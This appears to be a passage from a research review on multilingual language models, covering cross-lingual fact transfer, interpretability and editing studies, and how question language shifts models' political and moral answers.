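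Goldman and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with hints in the prompt. Its transfer score was 62.3% without hints, 70.0% when the prompt named the source language, 75.8% when it gave the article's title, and 96.0% when it included the article itself, still in the source language. The model could therefore understand nearly all the questions and put the answers into the right language, so poor comprehension and faulty wording explain little of the shortfall in its score without hints.

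Using the article's title as a hint can give away the answer. For example, the article about Brad Pitt's German voice actor is called "Tobias Meister". Naming the source language reveals much less, so the rise of almost 8 points with that hint is better evidence that the model had stored some of the answers it had failed to give.

Larger models get more of these facts right but are not much better at transferring them between languages. Across seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, the overall score rose with almost every increase in size, but the transfer score rose only about 7 points from the 14-billion-parameter model to the largest, which has more than five times as many parameters.

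The benchmark relies on the assumption that if a language has no article on a subject, it has little other text about it either. But a model can learn the fact in that language from news sites, forums, or a translation of the article published after 2023. Some of what counts as transfer may therefore be separate learning, especially in newer models.

### Locally written questions

*MultiLoKo* selects questions by local interest, starting from paragraphs on the most visited Wikipedia pages in each of 31 languages. Annotators rated how local each topic was, from a singer unknown outside Sweden to YouTube. Native speakers then wrote 500 questions per language about the more local topics, and two other people answered each question to check it. Human translators put the non-English questions into English and the English questions into the other 30 languages.

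Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average accuracy, 34.4%, with a gap of almost 35 points between its best and worst languages. GPT-4o averaged 34.0%, but its gap was 49 points.

*MultiLoKo* tests whether the language of a question matters by subtracting a model's accuracy on English translations from its accuracy on the same questions in their original language. This difference, called the mother tongue effect, was 6.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 6.4 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Most models handle English best, so a positive difference means that the benefit of asking in the original language outweighed the model's weaker command of it. Mixtral 8x22B, a weaker model, did better in English.

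Claude 3.5 Sonnet's effect of 24.2 points looks like an artefact of the scoring. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a listed answer, and the researchers note that chat models often ignored the required format, especially in English. A model that writes a full sentence in English and a single name in Bengali would score higher in Bengali even if both answers were right.

Many of these local topics presumably also have an English article, because *MultiLoKo* does not exclude topics that do. A positive effect may therefore mean that the model learned the fact separately in both languages, but that the fact appeared more often in one language's training data.

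### Names in another script

In *ECLEKTIC*, Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred facts most easily between languages that share a script. Indonesian is unrelated to German or Spanish but uses the Latin alphabet, and facts transferred between it and those languages about as well as between German and Spanish. Scores for single pairs ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian), although the 100% score covers at most 16 questions.

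*Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tested five newer models that reason in writing before they answer. Qwen3 235B answered 32.8% of the ECLeKTic questions correctly when the question was in the same script as the source language and 26.0% when it was not. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 24.6% and 18.5%.

The researchers then used regression to control for the model, the source language and the model's reading comprehension in the language of the question. A shared script between the source and question languages raised the chance of a right answer by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Once they controlled for script, they found no detectable difference between related and unrelated languages, or even between the same language and different ones.

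That last result is surprising, and the choice of languages limits what it can show. Seven of ECLeKTic's 12 languages use the Latin alphabet, while Hebrew, Hindi and Korean each have a script that no other language in the set uses. For those three, "same script" always means "same language", so almost all the evidence for separating the two effects comes from European languages and Indonesian.

In a second, more direct experiment, Bandarkar and colleagues wrote the opening of each model's reasoning and included the question's key name in its original spelling. The control used the same opening without the name. Including the name added an average of 2.1 points across three models when the scripts differed and 0.5 when they matched. It closed 38% of the gap between scripts for Qwen3 235B, 20% for GPT-OSS-120B and 13% for GLM-4.5-Air.

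In some cases the model had stored the answer but did not connect it with the name when it was written in another script. Sometimes the question itself may be unclear. The name of a little-known monastery can have several plausible spellings in another script, so including the original name would clarify which monastery is meant.

### Reasoning in a language of the model's choice

If a model has stored an answer but fails to retrieve it when asked one way, asking another way may work. Diskind and colleagues had models consider where a fact comes from, choose a language, translate the question into it, answer in that language and translate the answer back. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, on ECLeKTic and CLIKE, a set of general facts from Wikidata in 13 languages.

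This raised accuracy by 16 points on CLIKE and 15 on ECLeKTic compared with direct answers. Reasoning in the language of the question used about the same amount of computing but added only 7 and 6 points. Always switching to English added 12 and 9.

When the model could choose the language freely, its accuracy on ECLeKTic was 53.1%, slightly higher than the 51.0% it scored when the researchers told it to use the fact's true source language. These figures count every right answer outside the source language, so they are not comparable with Goldman and colleagues' overall scores.

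The table gives Diskind and colleagues' accuracy on CLIKE, in percent, for some of the languages.

| Language of the question | Direct answer | Reasoning in the same language | Reasoning in English | Free choice of language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.5 | 72.6 | – | 75.5 |
| French | 64.4 | 70.7 | 70.5 | 74.9 |
| Hebrew | 49.4 | 62.2 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| Japanese | 39.3 | 52.6 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
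| Arabic | 43.3 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 67.0 |
| All 13 languages | 54.6 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 70.4 |

A free choice of reasoning language was only 3 points better than reasoning in English for English questions, but 14 points better than reasoning in Japanese for Japanese questions. Reasoning only in English did just as well as a free choice on the Japanese questions.

The models could not look anything up, and their parameters did not change. So if a model answers a question correctly only after the language changes, it either had already stored the relevant information or made a lucky guess.

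Luck is hard to rule out when a model gets many attempts. When the model tried each CLIKE question once in each of the 13 languages, it got at least one right answer for 86.3% of the questions, compared with 54.6% for a single direct answer. But 13 attempts in the question's own language also raised the figure to 76.1%. Most of the apparent hidden knowledge is therefore available without changing the language, and some of it is surely guesswork. The single-attempt figures in the table are better evidence because they do not give the model extra chances to guess correctly.

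*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also points to retrieval. It separates facts that a model never encoded from those it encoded but cannot recall. The strongest models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered directly, but only 11% to 12% when they reasoned first. Recall failures accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

Reasoning about a fact's origin can also improve a model's guesses. If a question asks where someone with a Japanese name was born, a model that knows nothing else about the person can still infer that a Japanese city is more likely to be right than a French one. An experiment with Persian shows that this effect can be large.

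### Removing facts from the training text

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained their own model, so they did not have to estimate what was in its training data. They started with a small English model of 572 million parameters and trained copies of it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian text, after deleting certain facts from some versions of that text.

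They then tested 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton, in both languages. The model had to pick the right answer from five options. The wrong answers were deliberately close to the right one, so the options for an Iranian's birthplace were all major Iranian cities. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in Persian.

| Persian training text | Facts the model got right in English | Facts it got wrong in English |
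|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Without sentences that contain both subject and answer | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| Complete | 59.7 | 32.1 |

Without any Persian text about the subjects, the model answered 39.9% of the questions correctly in Persian on facts it knew in English, compared with 27.5% for the model that had read no Persian at all. If the model answered correctly on every fact that transferred and guessed on the rest with 27.5% accuracy, then (39.9 − 27.5)/(100 − 27.5), or about 17%, of these facts transferred. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some of the correct English answers were also guesses.

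Deleting a similar amount of text at random did not lower accuracy, so the loss came from the missing facts. Deleting only the sentences that contained both subject and answer was not enough, probably because the model could still learn the connection from neighbouring sentences. The same problem could affect ECLeKTic, where researchers can only assume that a fact is absent from a language.

When Oji and colleagues replaced the close wrong answers with random ones, accuracy on the facts known in English rose from 39.9% to 49.9%. Accuracy rose because the model could now match a Persian name with an Iranian city, not because it had learned anything more.

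Facts whose subjects appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text hardly transferred, while those with 100,000 to 10 million mentions transferred 46% to 51% of the time. Facts about Persian culture transferred less often than general ones (25.0% against 41.5%), but the model answered correctly in English on only about 24 of the 114 Persian facts, so the 25.0% amounts to six facts.

These results probably understate transfer in commercial models, which are far larger and have usually seen a famous name in both scripts. Oji and colleagues' model had to link a Persian spelling it had never seen to an English one. But seeing the name may not be enough, since accuracy fell to 35.6% when the researchers put the Persian names back in sentences that gave no relevant facts.

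### Reading out the intermediate layers

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which revises a list of numbers called the hidden state. Normally, the model converts only the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's hidden state, which gives a rough idea of what the model would have answered at that point.

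In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) used this technique on two older models, LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M. They asked about 2,619 facts, in 12 languages for LLaMA2 and seven for BLOOM. When they asked LLaMA2 in Chinese about the capital of Canada, the leading candidate in its middle layers was the English word "Ottawa", but its final answer was the Chinese word for Toronto.

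Wang and colleagues describe three stages in how LLaMA2 answers a factual question. The early layers identify the type of fact requested. From about layer 12, the correct answer rises in the model's ranking of possible answers, both in English and in the language of the question. From about layer 28, the English form falls in the ranking while the form in the question's language continues to rise. When the final answer was wrong, the correct one had often ranked first in the middle layers and then fallen during the switch to the output language.

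The team then tried to repair the switch by skipping the final layers. In their place, they used a linear formula that predicts the last hidden state from an earlier one, fitted on questions the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM. Each net gain equals about one-sixth of the model's original errors. This shows that some answers are lost at the output stage, but not how many, because the formula is only an approximation.

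*PolyFact* (2026) describes a simpler failure at the same stage. When asked questions in languages with a Latin script, the OLMo 2 models sometimes gave the right answer in English instead. A researcher who looks only for the German name of a city will mark the English name as wrong, although the model has named the right city.

*ECLEKTIC* suggests that output errors matter less in stronger models. When given the article containing the answer, Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely failed to express it. The two studies also tested different kinds of facts. Wang and colleagues used well-known ones, such as capitals, which a model is likely to have stored, so more of its errors can arise at the output stage.

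### Editing a fact in one language

Researchers can also test whether a model uses the same stored fact in two languages by changing the fact in one and checking the other. Knowledge editing alters a small part of the model's parameters so that it gives a chosen wrong answer, such as a false birthplace for Alan Turing. If an edit made in English also makes the model give the false birthplace in French, the two languages probably share a representation of the fact.

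In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) edited 500 known facts in each language in models with 7 billion parameters, then checked whether the edits carried over to other languages. They found that a model can answer a factual question correctly in two languages without a shared representation of the fact. When BLOOM answered correctly in one language, it also answered correctly in a language with a different script 36% of the time on average, but only 8.4% of successful edits carried over.

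Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian shared more edits with each other than with languages in the Latin alphabet, but fewer known facts. Agreement between answers is therefore a poor guide to whether the languages share a representation.

On average, the models answered 42.5% of the factual questions correctly in at least one of the 13 languages, but only 27.6% in their best language. If they shared facts perfectly across languages, accuracy in the best language could rise by about half. Some of the 42.5% must be lucky guesses, though, because the models had many chances to answer each question correctly.

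*CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) edited 1,000 facts in a single batch, once in Chinese and once in English. Most of the facts were about Chinese culture. With one editing method on Llama 3 8B, the Chinese edits succeeded 63.2% of the time when tested in Chinese, but only 19.6% in English. The English edits succeeded 75.5% of the time in English and 44.4% in Chinese.

The 44.4% is probably not a sign of partial transfer. Another method, which seems to have barely changed this model, produced 42% to 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English, whichever language the researchers edited in. An unedited model would presumably get these scores from partial matches. If so, neither set of edits transferred to the other language.

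Hu and colleagues also found that Chinese and English edits changed the hidden states in nearly orthogonal (unrelated) directions, and that editing in both languages at once produced almost exactly the sum of the two changes. They conclude that the model stores knowledge of the two languages in separate spaces. But they measured this in the deeper layers, where Wang and colleagues found that models switch to the output language. An edit that makes the model write a Chinese name should change the hidden states there in a different direction from one that makes it write an English name, even if both start from the same stored fact.

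Editing is also imprecise. Ifergan and colleagues report that the edited models kept their answers to unrelated questions only a little over 70% of the time on average. The editing methods also attach the new answer to the model's internal representation of the subject. If "Turing" in Latin letters and in Hebrew letters lead to the same stored fact by different routes, an edit may change only one route. So when an edit fails to transfer to another language, the model may store the fact separately for each language, or it may store the fact once and reach it by separate routes. The experiments with original names suggest that access is at least part of the problem.

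### Where the accounts of shared and separate processing conflict

The best-known evidence for shared processing comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers built a more readable copy of parts of the model, with 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept, such as smallness. They traced which features influenced an answer, then checked the tracing by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model.

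Researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in French and Chinese too. When they swapped the features that mark the language, the model gave the same answer in another language.

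Features overlapped most in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were largely specific to each language. English was the default output language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) examines models trained on different proportions of English and finds shared representations even when no language dominates the training data, so these representations do not depend on English.

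Every large language has plenty of text about size, so we should expect a model to form a common concept for the opposite of "small". Who dubs Brad Pitt is a very different kind of fact, because it may appear mostly in text written in the language of the dub. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are the successes.

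Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, reached a different conclusion with the logit lens. They tested three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 on multiple-choice questions in many languages. At each layer, they compared the probability of the answers in the language of the question with that of their English translations. The smaller models favoured English in the middle layers, as LLaMA2 had, while the larger ones favoured the language of the question. Gemma 2 27B did so from layer 22 onwards.

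When hidden states leaned away from English, accuracy and agreement between languages were generally lower, though the pattern was less clear in the larger models. To test whether this lean was a cause, Lim and colleagues calculated the average difference between the hidden states for English questions and for the same questions in another language, then added it to the hidden states while the model was answering. Shifting the states towards English made the answers more like the English ones and improved the smaller models' accuracy, while shifting them away made the answers diverge and clearly lowered accuracy.

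The findings conflict most on the effect of model size. Lim and colleagues found that larger models rely more on language-specific processing, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features across languages than a smaller model does, especially between English and Chinese.

Part of the conflict may come from the measurements. The logit lens shows which words a hidden state is closest to, but a state that already encodes the Japanese wording can also contain a concept shared across languages. Lim and colleagues' prompts also listed the possible answers in the language of the question, and they supplied the earlier tokens when scoring an answer of several tokens. A larger model may be better at copying or continuing that text, which would raise the score for the local language even if the model had no separate store of knowledge for it. Their steering results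 are stronger evidence because copying explains them less well.

Another approach is to measure how far a model's internal state moves when the same question is presented differently. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, asked 16 models about 4,411 facts and mathematical problems in different wordings, formats, contexts and languages. They took the hidden state just before the answer and removed any shift common to all questions, such as the general effect of switching to another language. They then divided the remaining movement by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind to get d. The stability score is 1/(1 + d), so a score of 0.5 means the state moved by the typical distance between two such items.

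On factual questions, Qwen2.5 32B's internal states were less stable than Llama 3 70B's (an average of 0.39 against 0.64), although Qwen was more accurate (86.6% against 78.5%). A model can therefore answer well even when its internal states vary greatly. Within a single model, however, stability predicted which answers would last. After the researchers changed the questions in a new way, Qwen2.5 7B stayed right on 83.8% of the more stable items it had first answered correctly and 66.3% of the less stable ones.

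The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was more accurate on average than the 14-billion-parameter version (81.1% compared with 78.4%) but less stable (0.48 compared with 0.55). The stability score combines the effects of changing the language, wording, format and context, so it can't be used to tell how much of the difference is due to language alone.

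## How language and wording change answers on politics and morals

A model can name the same capital in English and German because it has learned the right answer from text in each language. But a question such as whether Switzerland should ban face coverings in public has no right answer to learn. If the model answers yes in both languages, it may have an opinion, or something like one. It may also answer yes to nearly everything or repeat a stock reply from its training as a chat assistant, or the answers may match by coincidence.

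If a model gives conflicting answers to a factual question, at least one of them is wrong. But if it supports a ban in English and opposes it in German, there is no answer key to show which answer is wrong, or whether either is. High accuracy guarantees high agreement on yes-or-no factual questions, but not on contested ones. Even the most knowledgeable model could give the same answer in both languages every time or never, so contested questions can still reveal an effect of language in models that have become too accurate for factual tests to detect one.

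### Swiss referenda in four languages

Before each federal vote, the Swiss government publishes a booklet that explains the proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. In June 2026, Barmettler used these texts to ask models how they would vote on 48 proposals from the previous five years. The models read the booklet's short summary and had to reply with only yes or no, at temperature 0. The table gives the share of proposals on which all of a model's usable answers agreed, and how often it voted yes in each language.

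| Model | Same vote in every language | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
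| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

GPT-5.4 changed its vote on one proposal, Claude on three, Llama on 20 and Mistral on 24. Barmettler also gave the models longer versions of the texts, with background and arguments. Each model kept between 81% and 96% of its votes across the three lengths. For most of the models, changing the language altered about as many votes as changing the amount of information.

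In Italian, Llama voted yes on 94% of the proposals, which looks more like a response bias than a political position. Barmettler classified a yes as the progressive vote on 23 of the 48 proposals and the conservative vote on 17, so Llama must have approved most of both kinds.

Mistral's results are harder to interpret. Even if its 20 or so refusals in Romansh were all counted as no votes, it would have approved about 23 proposals in Romansh and only 8 in German. Only about 60,000 people regularly speak Romansh, so Mistral was probably trained on little text in it and may have misread some of the summaries. Barmettler also counted any ambiguous or multi-paragraph reply as a refusal, so some of the 20 may be answers in the wrong format.

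French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss cantons often vote differently, but the models did not appear to imitate this pattern. The gap between a model's French and German answers did not correlate significantly with the gap between the cantons (−0.23, p = 0.11), although 48 votes are too few to rule out a modest link.

GPT-5.4's high consistency across languages could come from memorized referendum results rather than opinions. Its German votes matched the actual result on 47 of the 48 proposals, and news reports of those results were probably in its training data. A model that has memorized a result can repeat it in any language. Barmettler argues that this doesn't affect the comparison between languages, because memorization would make answers consistent and some models were very inconsistent. That argument works for Mistral and Llama, but GPT-5.4's consistency is exactly what memorization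 would produce. He also found no significant drop in matches with the actual results for votes held after a model's release, but the two models for which he gives figures, Command A and Llama, had only eight such votes each.

### Separating language from wording

The four booklets differ in wording as well as language, and a model might have changed its vote if someone had only reworded the German text. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) varied language and wording separately. It used the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Both axes run from −10 to +10.

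Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Large) answered the official English, Spanish and French versions of the questionnaire four times each, at a temperature of 0.5 and with each statement sent in a separate request. The researchers then repeated the test with new Spanish and French machine translations from DeepL, which worded 55 of the 62 Spanish statements differently from the official version. Finally, they reworded the questionnaire in all three languages by translating it into German and back.

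The table shows how far each model moved on the economic axis when the language changed from English. A positive figure is a move to the right.

| Model | Spanish, official | Spanish, new translation | Spanish, reworded | French, official | French, new translation | French, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 | +4.78 | +5.63 | +2.59 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 | −0.94 | −1.92 | −2.03 |
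| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 | +0.31 | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 | −1.31 | −1.75 | −1.53 |

In the "reworded" columns, the English questionnaire has new wording too.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested whether each shift depended on a few statements by redrawing the statements at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculating the shift each time. They treated a shift as clear if the middle 90% of the results lay on one side of zero. Of the 30 shifts (five models, two axes and three language pairs), 13 were clear under the official wording. With the new translations, all 13 kept their sign and 12 stayed clear. Mistral's economic shift between English and Spanish was no longer clear, having shrunk from −1.72 to −1.19. Four smaller shifts that were not clear under the official wording changed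 sign, including Qwen's economic shift between French and Spanish, which went from −0.31 to a clear +1.06.

Across the five models, the shifts from the official and the new translations have correlations of 0.94 or higher. The comparisons with English are slightly weaker evidence, because both translations are compared with the same English answers. If the official English wording pushed a model to the left, Spanish and French would look further right in both translations. The comparison between Spanish and French doesn't use the English answers, and its correlations are just as high (0.95 and 0.98). So a peculiar official translation can't explain the main pattern.

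Rewording the statements changed the results more, especially in Spanish. GPT-3.5's move to the right in Spanish disappeared, and four of the five models now moved clearly to the left in Spanish, where only Mistral had before. Much of this probably comes from changes in the English answers. Rewording the English statements moved four models between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right on the economic axis, while switching from official English to official Spanish had moved the models by only 0.8 points on average. The researchers don't attribute the English figures to wording alone, because they collected the answers in separate sessions and because translating a statement into German and back can change its meaning. Still, anyone who had tested only the official English and Spanish versions would have attributed to language a difference no larger than rewording the English can produce. Rewording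 changed the French shifts less.

Random sampling explains less of the shifts. Every shift that was clear at the stricter 95% level was more than twice its standard deviation across the four runs.

In the paper, four or five of the ten possible pairs of models swap places on an axis when the language changes from English to Spanish or French. A single model can cause several swaps. On the economic axis, Mistral is furthest right of the five models in English and furthest left in the official Spanish translation, which accounts for all four swaps in that comparison. Other pairs are so close that their order means little. The three OpenAI models, for example, are within 0.07 points of each other on the economic axis in English. Only three or four swaps per axis appeared under both the official and the new translation.

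A score on an axis can also stay the same while the answers behind it change. Qwen's economic position was identical in English and official Spanish, but its answers to some statements must have differed, with the differences cancelling out. Redrawing the statements gave shifts from about −0.7 to +0.7, whereas identical answers would have given a shift of zero every time.

When the researchers switched to another questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, they again found differences between languages, but often in different models. GPT-3.5 no longer moved to the right in Spanish, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen now clearly moved to the left. Only Mistral clearly moved to the left on both questionnaires. If a model had fixed opinions in Spanish that differed from its English ones, the two questionnaires should have shown a more similar pattern.

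### Why some studies find little effect of language

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked six models whether they agreed with 239 statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The statements came from European voting advice applications, websites that compare a voter's views with those of the parties. Overall, the models' answers were no further left or right in any of the other languages than in English. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which got more support in German, Spanish and Italian.

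A model's positions could still match across languages by coincidence, so Weeber and colleagues tried to change them through training. They trained one copy each of two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, to agree with left-wing statements and reject right-wing ones, and another copy of each to do the reverse. The statements came from English-language party manifestos. This English-only training shifted the models' answers by almost the same amount in all five languages.

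This is more transfer between languages than the fact-editing experiments would suggest, since a false birthplace that researchers insert in one language often fails to appear in another. However, twenty thousand training examples can change a model's general political leaning, whereas an edit changes one name. The experiment shows that a new leaning spreads between languages, but not that the original answers had a common source, and the researchers say they can't identify how the transfer works.

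The choice of languages can't explain the conflict with Levy Yeyati and colleagues, because both studies include English, Spanish and French. A more likely reason is that Weeber and colleagues averaged much more. They took 30 samples for each wording of each prompt, averaged over the wordings, and then compared the average position on a policy issue. This removes most of the variation from any one phrasing and lets opposite changes on individual statements cancel out. An average also hid changes in the Swiss results, where DeepSeek's yes rate stayed between 54% and 60% in all four languages even though it gave conflicting votes on 19% of the proposals.

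Weeber and colleagues also began with 15 models and kept only the six that passed at least half of their tests for stable answers across wordings. A model whose answers change when a statement is reworded will probably also answer differently when it is translated, so the filter favoured agreement between languages. The filter can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-3.5 passed it and was the model whose answers moved furthest in the Political Compass study.

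The test may also have missed some differences because they were too small to detect. For example, only 19 of the 239 statements concern law and order. The language effects on that issue were larger than the overall effects but were not statistically significant, which doesn't show that the model's position was the same in every language.

According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues' review of earlier work, *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports more statistically significant differences between languages in larger models. But it also reports that these models' positions are mostly closer together across languages. Both can be true if larger models' answers vary less at random, because small differences are then easier to detect.

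Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. In September 2026, they tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on the Political Compass in 14 languages. For each model, they drew 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer format, option order and other prompt features, then calculated how much each feature moved the result. Language typically moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved the models about as far as French and German did, so the effect did not divide simply between languages with much and little training text.

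These figures are standard deviations across languages. If the positions follow a normal distribution, two languages picked at random differ on average by 2/√π times the standard deviation, or about 0.6 to 0.9 points. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' main test, the average difference between English and Spanish was 0.80 points on the economic axis and 0.86 on the social one. The effect is therefore roughly the same size across the studies, even though they tested different models. The French shifts were larger, mostly because of GPT-3.5.

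Debevc and colleagues had each model play several political roles, such as a libertarian left-winger or an authoritarian right-winger. They found that changing the language shifted the roles' positions but kept them in the same order. This is compatible with the finding that models swap places, because that finding compares different models rather than roles played by the same model. In the larger models, the opposing roles are far enough apart that a shift of less than a point can't reverse them, but two OpenAI models 0.03 points apart can easily swap.

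Their study also gives a reason to distrust some agreement between languages. A model that picks answers at random lands near the centre of the Political Compass in every language, so it seems very consistent. The smallest Gemma 3 model did this, with exactly half of its answers pointing left or libertarian, as expected by chance.

The same caution applies to GPT-3.5, whose answers to the official French version put it close to the centre (−0.87 on the economic axis and +0.31 on the social one). It may have appeared to move to the right partly because the French statements had less influence on its answers. Its answers to the two French versions had a correlation of 0.83, so it wasn't simply guessing.

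### Disputes between countries

The effect of language may be easier to predict when the speakers of two languages are on opposite sides of a conflict. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues, most of them international, and translated the questions into the languages of the countries involved. Two of the models couldn't answer the translated questions. On seven issues that set speakers of different languages against each other, the others took opposite sides in the two languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish.

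Alali and colleagues suggest that Greek training text more often supports the Greek position and Turkish text the Turkish one, so the language of the prompt determines which text has more influence. This is plausible, and it would explain why the direction is so much clearer here than in the Swiss votes, where French and German speakers read about the same domestic proposals. But the study did not examine the models' training text, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

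A one-line argument for the other side changed answers almost as often as a new language did. Among the seven models that could answer in translation, the argument changed the answer in 27 cases and the new language in 30. The researchers translated only 18 of the 24 issues, which limited the count for language, but for issues with two languages they counted a change if the answer changed in either one, which could raise it. They also used a temperature of 0.9 and based each stance on a majority of three differently worded questions, without repeating any identical question. Some of the reversals may therefore be random, especially on issues such as Kashmir, where eight of the nine models already gave conflicting answers to different English wordings.

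### Moral judgements

A model's moral verdict can change between languages because it weighs considerations differently or because it becomes stricter overall. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, tried to find out which happens between English and Chinese. They collected 847 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese source. In one case, wealthy parents won't support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese.

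Nine models that reason in writing before they answer judged each story in English and in Chinese. For each version, they were told to reason in English in one test and in Chinese in another. Changing the reasoning language shifted the share of guilty verdicts on the Reddit stories by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the story language shifted it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same. The models were generally more lenient in Chinese. The reasoning language still had about twice the effect of the story language when the researchers replaced the original translations with Google Translate, so the difference wasn't due to the original translator.

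Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning language matters more, but this holds only for the overall share of guilty verdicts. When they counted individual verdicts that flipped, changing the story's language flipped about as many as changing the reasoning language. On the Chinese dilemmas, four of the nine models flipped clearly more often when the story's language changed. The two measures probably differ because reasoning in Chinese makes verdicts mostly more lenient, while translating the story makes some more lenient and others harsher, so many of those changes cancel out in the overall share. Counting flips is therefore more suitable for studying beliefs about particular cases.

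The models' moral priorities barely changed across language conditions. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and fairness predicted each model's verdicts, then ranked them. The rankings from different conditions had an average correlation of 0.88. A model may therefore give similar weight to the same considerations in English and Chinese but have a higher threshold for blame in one language, which resembles a response bias more than a second moral outlook.

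The leniency has other possible explanations too. The Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long as the English, and more lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter reasoning. Some models from Chinese companies also kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English. Each model judged each version only once, at temperature 0, so the study can't show how many verdicts were close calls.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, cover more languages and compare the models with people. They tested 13 open models, including versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of their datasets contains the majority moral judgements of people who answered in each language, so the models' answers can be scored against people's answers in the same language. The models' score (weighted F1, where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.75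 in English, between 0.57 and 0.63 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

If a model adopted the moral views common among a language's speakers, its answers should match theirs well in all six languages. The low Hindi score could mean that the models apply English-speaking morality to Hindi, but they may also read Hindi less well. The written explanations of Qwen 3.5 27B provide some further evidence. Farid and colleagues had another model classify them, and arguments about the best overall outcome were the most common type in every language except Hindi, where arguments about duty were. As in Li and colleagues' study, the verdicts varied more between languages than the reasons did.

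*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of this kind, asked 19 models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, such as a boy or an elderly man. The researchers used Google Translate to put 460 scenarios into 107 languages, asked each with the two options in both orders, and compared the results with some 40 million human answers to similar dilemmas. Most models matched people poorly. The match varied by language, but it was not systematically worse in languages with few speakers. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

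*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) had more positive results. It found models fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, and about as consistent as its human participants. The study covered only four languages, and GPT-4 wrote the questions, paraphrases and translations.

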